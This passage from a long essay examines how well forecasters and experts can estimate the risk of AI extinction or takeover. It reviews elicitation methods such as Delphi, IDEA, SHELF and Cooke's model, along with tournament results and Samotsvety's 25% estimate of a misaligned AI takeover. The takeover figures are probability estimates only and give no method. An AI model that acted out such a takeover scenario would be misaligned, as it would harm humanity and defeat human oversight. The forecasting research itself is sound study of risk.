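These numbers are so large mainly because the two hypothetical forecasters predict different events, so luck on ordinary events hides the tiny difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, their scores would differ only where the true chance was below 1%. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, including about 1,000 for events that unlikely. Checking the low forecasts separately takes even fewer. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will.

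So researchers can detect exaggerated small risks when they have hundreds of comparable cases. They have no comparable cases for AI extinction, so this part of the argument adds little to the point about missing precedents, which is strong by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. These concerns are plausible, but the size of the bias is unknown.

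Their claim that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range is less convincing. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The best answer under a standard scoring rule is the average, 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. This is a hundred times the figure the forecaster thinks most likely, but it is the correct overall probability, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated the estimate.

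### Replies to the argument

A common reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because their decisions imply them. Suppose a safety law would cost £10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do £10 trillion of damage. If only money matters, the law is worth passing when the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, since 0.5 × 0.2% × £10 trillion = £10 billion. A government that rejects the law on financial grounds is acting as if the chance is 0.2% or lower.

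This reply shows that refusing to give a number doesn't make a decision neutral, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number. The government could also reject the law for other reasons, such as a principle against restricting people on the basis of speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view and put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but one reader commented that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either. Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. In the example, the assumption that the law would halve the risk is as much a guess as the 0.2% figure.

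Researchers can also test forecasters on smaller, related events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 political events over two years, and found individual skill surprisingly consistent over time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this approach for AI milestones such as economic effects, but warn that questions precise enough to score may not capture what matters. For example, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

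A good record on smaller events should raise our trust in a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, but probably not by much. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that people who had learned to give better probabilities on one task improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. The St. Louis forecasters' skill at predicting rain at one gauge didn't carry over to predicting rain at one or more of 20 gauges. The difference between predicting a failed safety test and predicting human extinction is far larger.

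A more promising reply is that a rough range may be enough to choose between policies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. If the probability of the disaster in the example were anywhere in that range, the £10 billion law would be worth its cost. A £200 billion law would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 4%, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold. Rough estimates can therefore support cheap precautions more easily than expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The first reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

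Whaling quotas show how a cautious bound can guide a decision. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how the International Whaling Commission decided how many bowhead whales Inuit hunters could take without shrinking the population. Its members could not agree on how to weigh a whale against the hunters' needs, so they looked for a number of whales that had only a 5% chance of being too many and set the quota slightly below it, rather than trying to calculate the best quota. Over the next ten years, the hunt continued and the whale population grew.

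The commission could do this because its scientists had a population model and data on whales. They had run the model with high, medium and low assumptions and treated the spread of results as a range, but in 1991 they rejected that method because the range had no clear meaning as a probability. The spread of experts' p(doom) figures also has no clear meaning as a probability, and it isn't based on an accepted model.

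## Trials of methods for eliciting expert judgment

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by AI in time to learn from it, but researchers can change how they ask experts for one. In structured elicitation, researchers follow a fixed protocol with defined questions, separate estimates from each expert, feedback and a set rule for combining the answers. They have tested such protocols mainly on quantities and outcomes they could check within about a year, such as starfish numbers, disease rates and election results.

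Some methods make experts' answers more stable, so that they depend less on the question's wording or on who else is in the room, and others make the answers more accurate. A method can do either without doing the other.

### Defining the terms

The simplest method is to define the event in writing and ask for a number instead of a word like "likely". This is meant to reduce the variation in estimates caused by people reading the same sentence differently.

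In March 1951 a US intelligence report said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, said about 65%. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all worked on the text and agreed to the sentence.

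No attack came. A forecast of 20% would have received a good Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% a bad one of 0.64, and the board's sentence was consistent with either forecast.

Kent proposed a table that tied five phrases to numbers, such as "probable" to 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* to see how far people already agreed. Among the analysts, 90% put "probably" within 10 points of 75%. Only 49% came that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility", and their answers clustered around two different values. Words for amounts were even harder to quantify. Almost half of those who answered said that no range of numbers could capture "considerable". The "severe" in "severe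 disempowerment" is also a word for an amount, and giving that outcome a percentage doesn't define how much disempowerment counts as severe.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a table like Kent's, in which "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look at the table, and others saw a range of numbers beside each word.

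A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Access to the table helped only a little. When the sentence itself included the numbers, the share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the 10% limit.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found a bigger effect with 924 people and the scale that US intelligence agencies use. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up box helped much less, probably because many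 readers never opened them. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of these data, describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which ranges without words also did better than words without ranges, so the words may not be needed.

These experiments show that numbers help readers understand what probability a writer meant. They don't show that the writer's estimate was accurate, because a reader who sees "5–20%" can score well by copying it, even if it is wrong.

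The layout of an answer scale can also matter. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists. When the doctors marked several answers on one plain line, they tended to space the marks out neatly. The team switched to a separate scale for each question, marked with both words and numbers, and collected 150–200 probabilities an hour. The doctors liked it, but they read "improbable" as 5% or less although the scale placed it near 15%. The team showed that the scale is practical but, without a control group, could not show that it improved the answers.

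There is less direct evidence about how an event's definition affects estimates. Budescu and colleagues noticed that readers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The vagueness of the first event may have changed how people read the probability, but the sentences also differed in other ways. They recommend defining events as precisely as possible and keeping doubt about the definition separate from doubt about the outcome. This is sensible advice for questions about AI, but nobody seems to have tested how much a sharper definition of "AI catastrophe" would narrow the spread of answers.

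### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without a meeting. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons given for them, and the experts answer again. This continues for a few rounds. The method is meant to reduce the influence of loud or famous colleagues, and it lets people correct careless first answers.

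In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi beat the simple average of separate estimates in 12 comparisons, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary group discussion in five comparisons, lost in one and tied in two. However, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that experts' answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

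Experts' estimates can move closer together without anyone learning anything about the event. If five experts say 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and each then moves halfway to the median of 10%, their new answers are 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the median is the same. Hanea and colleagues conclude that improvement seems to depend on feedback that includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

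Delphi also makes misunderstandings hard to spot, because the experts never speak to each other. For example, if Clara put doom at 25%, meaning death or loss of control, and David put it at 2%, meaning extinction alone, they might both move to about 13% in a Delphi exercise that showed them only numbers. They would seem to have settled a disagreement, but they would have averaged the answers to two different questions.

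### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) keeps Delphi's separate estimates but adds a discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Each person investigates the questions and gives a private estimate. The facilitator then shows everyone the results under code names, and the group discusses why they differ, what the questions mean and what evidence there is. Each person then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the group, and an analyst averages these second estimates.

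For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step question. It asks for

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same confidence level, usually 80%. If L is the lowest value, B the best guess, U the highest value and C the stated confidence, the new limits are

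Lower = B − (B − L) × 80%/C

Upper = B + (U − B) × 80%/C

If an expert gives a low estimate of 10, a best estimate of 30 and a high estimate of 60, with 60% confidence in that range, rescaling it to 80% confidence gives a range from 30 − 20 × 80/60 ≈ 3.3 to 30 + 30 × 80/60 = 70. The expert sees this new range before the second round and can change it.

The four-step question is mainly meant to reduce overconfidence. In 2010 Speirs-Bridge and co-authors tested it on epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists in three small studies. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but less so than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared it with a three-point question, it reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to twice that size.

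It is less clear which part of the question helps. Hemming and colleagues ask for the extremes first so that experts consider surprising outcomes and don't anchor on their own best guess. However, three later experiments with 550 people found that asking for the range first did little to improve the best guess.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole protocol with 76 people, who forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy. Before discussion, 69% of the typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth; afterward, 77% did, a gain of about one question per group. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The gains in accuracy were small, and some of the improvement may have come from simply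 thinking again, since no group answered twice without a discussion.

A question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish shows both the value and the limits of the method. In one group, all but one participant estimated 0.5 or less, and the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, that participant and two others revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true density was 0.14. The discussion greatly reduced the error, but taking the median of the initial estimates would have removed most of it on its own. The final average also remained above the outbreak threshold of 0.22, although the true density was below it.

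For one-off events, experts using IDEA give a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability and are not asked the confidence question. Its developers used this version from 2011 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. In total, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method did well compared with an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

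The upper and lower probabilities are hard to interpret. If someone says the chance of extinction by AI is between 2% and 30%, no future event could show that the range was too narrow. Hanea and colleagues accept this and say they ask for the bounds mainly to make people think harder about the best estimate.

IDEA's discussion probably does more than Delphi to expose different readings of a question. Clara and David would soon discover that they had different outcomes in mind. The private first round also lets people form their own estimates before they see anyone else's. But everyone sees those estimates before the second round, so a confident colleague's number can still anchor the others. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run trials of rare-disease treatments, advises showing the estimates without names so that senior doctors don't sway the rest.

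### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, produces a single probability curve for the whole group. Each expert first writes down a plausible range and a few points within it, such as the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator turns these judgements into probability curves and shows them to the group. After a discussion, the experts try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The facilitator then draws a curve to match and asks the experts whether its implications seem right, such as a 10% chance that the value is above 80.

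The imaginary observer makes agreement easier because the experts don't have to give up their own opinions. An expert can still think the probability is 2% while accepting that an outsider who had heard everyone would say 8%. The final curve therefore doesn't represent any expert's own belief, and a reader who sees only the curve can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

Few studies have tested SHELF directly. In 2021 Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson compared it with equal weighting and Cooke's model, using experts' judgements for a clinical trial. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single elicitation, and another facilitator or group might have done worse. Hanea and colleagues warn that groups striving for consensus can become overconfident or more extreme, or fall into groupthink. SHELF has experts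 make their first judgements privately, which should reduce that danger but can't remove it, because the final step happens in the group.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer the questions of interest and perhaps ten test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, they give a low, middle and high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

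These values create four bins. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. Let p₁ to p₄ be these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ the shares that the expert actually gets. The mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With N test questions, the analyst calculates it by comparing 2 × N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a uniform distribution over all reasonable values, so narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

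Suppose Jonas and Karin each answer ten test questions.

| | Jonas | Karin |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Share of the total weight | 80% | 20% |

Karin's ranges are narrower, but four of the ten true answers fall outside them, when only one should. Suppose that Jonas gives a 30% chance that a new vaccine will arrive before 2030, and Karin gives 70%. The combined forecast depends on how their answers are weighted. Equal weights produce 50%, while Cooke's weights produce 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. If the cut-off is 0.15, Karin is excluded and the forecast is Jonas's 30%.

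Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores can fall almost to zero, while information scores usually differ by much less. If Karin had missed six questions, three on each side, her calibration score would have been about 0.002 and her weight less than half a percent.

Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, so the weights are almost bound to score well on those questions. A fairer check is cross-validation, which sets the weights using some test questions and scores the combined forecast on the others.

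In 2008 Robert Clemen tested Cooke's weights on 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time and calculating the weights from the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in nine studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable to Cooke's weights would occur about one time in five. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the combined estimate for that question. Abigail Colson and Cooke later split the questions of 33 newer studies in many different ways, and Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the studies. If the methods were equally good, they would do better in 26 or more less than once in a thousand times.

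The weights probably help, at least by the measure that Colson and Cooke used. But that measure again multiplies calibration by information, which may favour a method designed to maximise that product. Critics also argue that differences between experts are too unstable to measure with a handful of questions. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence against this from the IARPA tournament, where past performance on similar questions helped to identify the most valuable forecasters.

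How the analyst combines the experts' answers may matter as much as how the experts are weighted. Suppose Jonas is almost sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and Karin is almost sure that it lies between 50 and 60. Averaging their limits gives 25 to 35, a range that both experts reject. Averaging their probability curves keeps both possibilities. IDEA usually averages limits because doing so is simple, but Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that large cross-validation studies, one of them covering 73 elicitations, found that averaging limits performs poorly. Cooke and co-authors reported in 2021 that the middle value of a weighted combination of curves improved on the average of the experts' own middle values by 65%. An equally weighted combination of curves improved on it by 46%, so most of the gain was possible without weighting the experts differently.

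The model doesn't make unclear questions clearer, and it needs good test questions to work. An analyst could test AI researchers with questions about next year's computing costs or benchmark scores. But good answers to those would be little evidence that an expert's probabilities about superintelligence are reliable, because calibration carried over poorly in the St. Louis rain forecasts.

### Training, teams and aggregation

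The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won the IARPA tournament. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the project's claim that its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams. That margin doesn't show which of the project's methods worked, but the project also tested them in randomised trials.

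In trials run during a forecasting tournament, some forecasters received less than an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events happen and averaging several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the training improved Brier scores by 6–11% over four years. Forecasters also worked either alone or in online teams that shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. Tetlock wrote that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

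Training seems to work outside the project too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of the harder training modestly reduced overconfidence. The researchers compared students with similar characteristics, which is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

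The project's third advantage was how it combined forecasts. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model based on 2,365 forecasters and 166 political questions. The model estimates whether a group's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are typically too far from zero, which means overconfidence, or too close to it, and corrects for this. If the correction doubles the log-odds, it squares the odds, so a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (49 to 9).

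Making an average estimate more extreme can be reasonable when each person knows something different. If ten people separately find different evidence for an event and each says 70%, someone with all the evidence should be more confident than any of them. But if they all read the same article, there is no extra evidence to combine. Many people who estimate AI risk have read the same arguments and heard the same few numbers, so it is doubtful that their average should be made more extreme.

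Like the correction for the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, this one is risky for small probabilities. Doubling the log-odds turns a 5% risk of extinction into 0.28%. The researchers in the tournament could at least estimate the right correction from outcomes, because half of the questions closed within 72 days.

The project therefore offers some of the best evidence that training, teamwork and aggregation can improve accuracy. IARPA supplied questions with deadlines and clear outcomes, so the project offers little evidence about loosely worded ones.

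### Breaking the problem down and considering the opposite

Decomposition means estimating the parts of a problem and then calculating the whole. For example, someone could estimate how many cups of tea people in Britain drink in a year by multiplying the population by the cups per person per day and by 365. The method is meant to reduce wild guesses about quantities that people have no direct sense of.

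In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested decomposition, which breaks an estimate into parts, on ten problems with 280 people. It improved accuracy when the answer was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made estimates worse for other problems. The benefit may not apply to the chance of an AI catastrophe, even if that is similarly uncertain. The participants estimated facts about the world, and their errors in different parts could partly cancel. In a chain of probabilities like Joseph Carlsmith's, the errors may all go in the same direction. Decomposition also requires choosing a list of steps, and that choice can affect the estimate in ways that a better method would prevent.

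In an even simpler method, called considering the opposite, people list reasons why their first answer might be wrong before giving a final one. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that listing reasons against a chosen answer made people's confidence more realistic, while listing reasons in favour did not. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite later studies that also found less overconfidence. They add that some question formats prompt people to consider the opposite indirectly. For example, people were slightly less overconfident when asked for the lower and upper ends of a range separately than when asked for the whole range at once.

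The technique also reduces the effect of anchors. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' average valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. When the experts first had to say why the suggested price might be wrong, the difference shrank to about 350 marks. Their valuations were more stable because they depended less on an arbitrary number.

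To consider the opposite of their estimate of AI risk, a person who says 2% should look for reasons why the risk might be higher, and one who says 95% should look for reasons why it might be lower. A survey that asked everyone to list ways in which AI could kill people would instead unpack the disaster into specific causes, which would probably raise most of the estimates.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

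*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, a form of peer prediction, for existential risks, where forecasters can't wait for an outcome. The organiser randomly divides people with excellent forecasting records into teams that can't communicate with each other. Each team predicts another team's median forecast and gets a score as soon as both have answered.

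Forecasters can be scored on how closely they predict the estimates of other good forecasters. To do this well, they should work out the true probability, because the others will be trying to do the same. The method is meant to discourage careless answers and exaggeration for effect. In a 2021 trial, Karger and co-authors found that people scored this way forecast about as accurately as people scored against real outcomes. They also noted that the two kinds of score were highly correlated, at least in the short run.

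The method's weakness is that teams can score well without telling the truth. If each team expects the other to say 5%, perhaps because 5% is the famous figure from a survey, both can answer 5% and get perfect scores, whether the evidence points to 0.1% or 30%. Karger and colleagues discuss ground rules that should make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Separating the teams prevents explicit deals, but it can't stop them from both choosing a number they already know.

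For short-range questions, researchers can check whether the teams' forecasts are accurate or merely match each other. They can't do this for extinction, so the 2021 result is only indirect support for using reciprocal scoring there. Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard" and want to trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict observable events. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't clarify vaguely defined events, so two teams that misread "disempowerment" in the same way can agree closely while forecasting the wrong event.

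### Which method helps with which problem

The table compares the methods on four problems: an unclear event, an anchor, the list of categories and overconfidence. "Shown by trial" means that an experiment or a check against outcomes found an improvement. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect an improvement but little direct evidence of one, and "untested" means there is neither. None of the trials involved human extinction, so even the best-supported entries may not apply to it.

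IDEA's mark for overconfidence is based on its four-step question, which it uses for quantities but not for one-off events. Written definitions are rated only "plausible" for unclear events because the trials mostly tested definitions of probability words. The column for category lists has the weakest evidence, since no trial here tried to remove experts' tendency to spread probability equally across the listed categories. A survey team could at least measure this tendency by randomly splitting a panel in half and giving each half a different list. Hanea and co-authors, who compare the design choices in IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model, call for larger experiments that other researchers can repeat.

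| Method | Unclear event | Anchor | Category list | Overconfidence | What improved in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written definitions and numbers | plausible | untested | untested | untested | stability: readers agreed more |
| Delphi | untested | untested | untested | untested | both: more agreement, usually more accuracy |
| IDEA | plausible | plausible | untested | shown by trial | accuracy, slightly |
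| SHELF | plausible | plausible | untested | plausible | accuracy, in one clinical elicitation |
| Cooke's model | untested | untested | untested | shown by trial | accuracy |
| Forecasting training | untested | plausible | untested | shown by trial | accuracy |
| Forecasting teams | plausible | untested | untested | plausible | accuracy |
| Statistical correction of pooled forecasts | untested | untested | untested | shown by trial | accuracy |
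| Decomposition | plausible | untested | untested | untested | accuracy, for extreme and uncertain quantities |
| Considering the opposite | untested | shown by trial | plausible | shown by trial | both: weaker anchoring, more realistic confidence |
| Reciprocal scoring | untested | untested | untested | plausible | accuracy, on questions with known outcomes |

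## Structured forecasting exercises on AI risk

If vague wording caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who answered precise questions and discussed them at length should give similar forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to testing this. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

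### Four months of argument

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if the world population fell below 5,000, and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Both definitions nearly pass the clarity test. The table shows the median probabilities of extinction caused by AI that the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

| Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
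|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' medians shrinks with later deadlines, but the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The difference usually matters more for policy, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. At today's population, the medians for 2100 imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths.

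As with Hubinger's figure, people could disagree about whether AI caused a plague that a terrorist designed with a chatbot. But this can't be the main reason for the gap between experts and superforecasters, because they also disagreed about extinction from any cause. The median expert put its probability at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Those experts came from all the tournament's fields, not just AI.

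Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

However, the discussions may not have been very good. In the comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that slow written threads suited such complex topics and wished for live calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

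The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% versus 19%). If less worried experts were more likely to find the exercise pointless and leave, the 3% median is higher than it would be for AI experts in general.

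### A spread of 100 billion to one

Disagreement within each group was far larger than the gap between the medians. Among nonzero answers, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. If the highest was around 10%, the lowest was around one in a trillion.

That ratio exaggerates the practical disagreement. One in a billion and one in a trillion differ by a factor of 1,000, but both may mean "this won't happen", and no government would treat them differently. Few people have practice telling such numbers apart. Some superforecasters also answered exactly 0%, and including them would make the ratio infinite. They may have rounded down or thought extinction impossible.

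The AI experts' answers are better evidence that large disagreements remain even when a question is worded precisely, because tiny probabilities were not a problem there. Apart from two much lower estimates, the 29 experts were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Both numbers are easy to type, and rounding to the nearest percentage point can't explain the gap between them.

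Some of this disagreement may still be about how to use numbers. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. They may believe civilisation is fragile in general, or they may write 5% where others with the same doubt write 0.1%. The tournament did not test experts with the odds and rare-event examples that changed the public's answers so much.

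Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, but the pattern could also arise because most participants gave low estimates of extinction. Someone who put the risk at 40% and assumed that others roughly agreed would predict the others' answers badly, whether or not 40% was right.

### How the early questions turned out

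The tournament also included shorter-range questions that could show which group understood AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Of the four questions on AI, three were about scores on tests of language models and one was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

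| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. A model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others, so the four results are close to being a single piece of evidence, with odds of perhaps 2 or 4 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1.

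The experts may also have succeeded because they expected fast progress in any technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecasts about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air were also less accurate than the superforecasters'. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

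The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of existential risk. This result does not settle the gap between the 0.38% and 3% estimates, but it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' estimate on the basis of their record.

Later results weaken that case further. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. Expecting slow progress is one reason to give a low estimate of extinction by 2100, so the superforecasters' estimates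 should probably be higher. It is unclear how much higher, because a more capable AI is not necessarily dangerous.

### Why Samotsvety said 25%

In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety, 2022). That is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two estimates are for different outcomes, so some of the gap must come from wording.

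The takeover question doesn't require anyone to die. That difference could explain the whole gap only if Samotsvety's members thought AI systems would leave at least 5,000 people alive in 98.5% of takeovers, since 1.5% of 25% is 0.38%. This is possible but seems too optimistic for a group so worried about misalignment. The tournament's question about catastrophe is a closer match, and superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance. If half of all takeovers killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, Samotsvety's figure would imply a 12.5% chance of catastrophe through takeover, about six times the superforecasters' estimate. That assumption is cautious compared with Christiano's view that half of takeovers kill most people.

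Samotsvety's question was also conditional on no other catastrophe happening before the relevant kind of AI existed. This condition makes little difference to the estimate. If an earlier catastrophe had a 10% chance and made a takeover impossible, the unconditional probability would be 22.5% (0.9 × 25%) instead of 25%.

The two groups also answered almost identically worded questions about when AGI would exist. Both questions defined AGI roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as much as that would. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance by 2070, even though that deadline was 28 years later. Different interpretations of "takeover" or "extinction" can't explain this gap, so the groups had a substantive disagreement about when AGI would arrive.

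The 11 forecasts behind the 25% also ranged widely, from 3% to 91.5%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, if the remaining forecasts were 5%, 20% and 50%, their odds would be 1/19, 1/4 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.236, which is a probability of 19%, while the ordinary average of the three forecasts is 25%. The combined estimate was 14% among the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. With so few people, one new member could noticeably change either the group's 25% or the subgroup's 14%.

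### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

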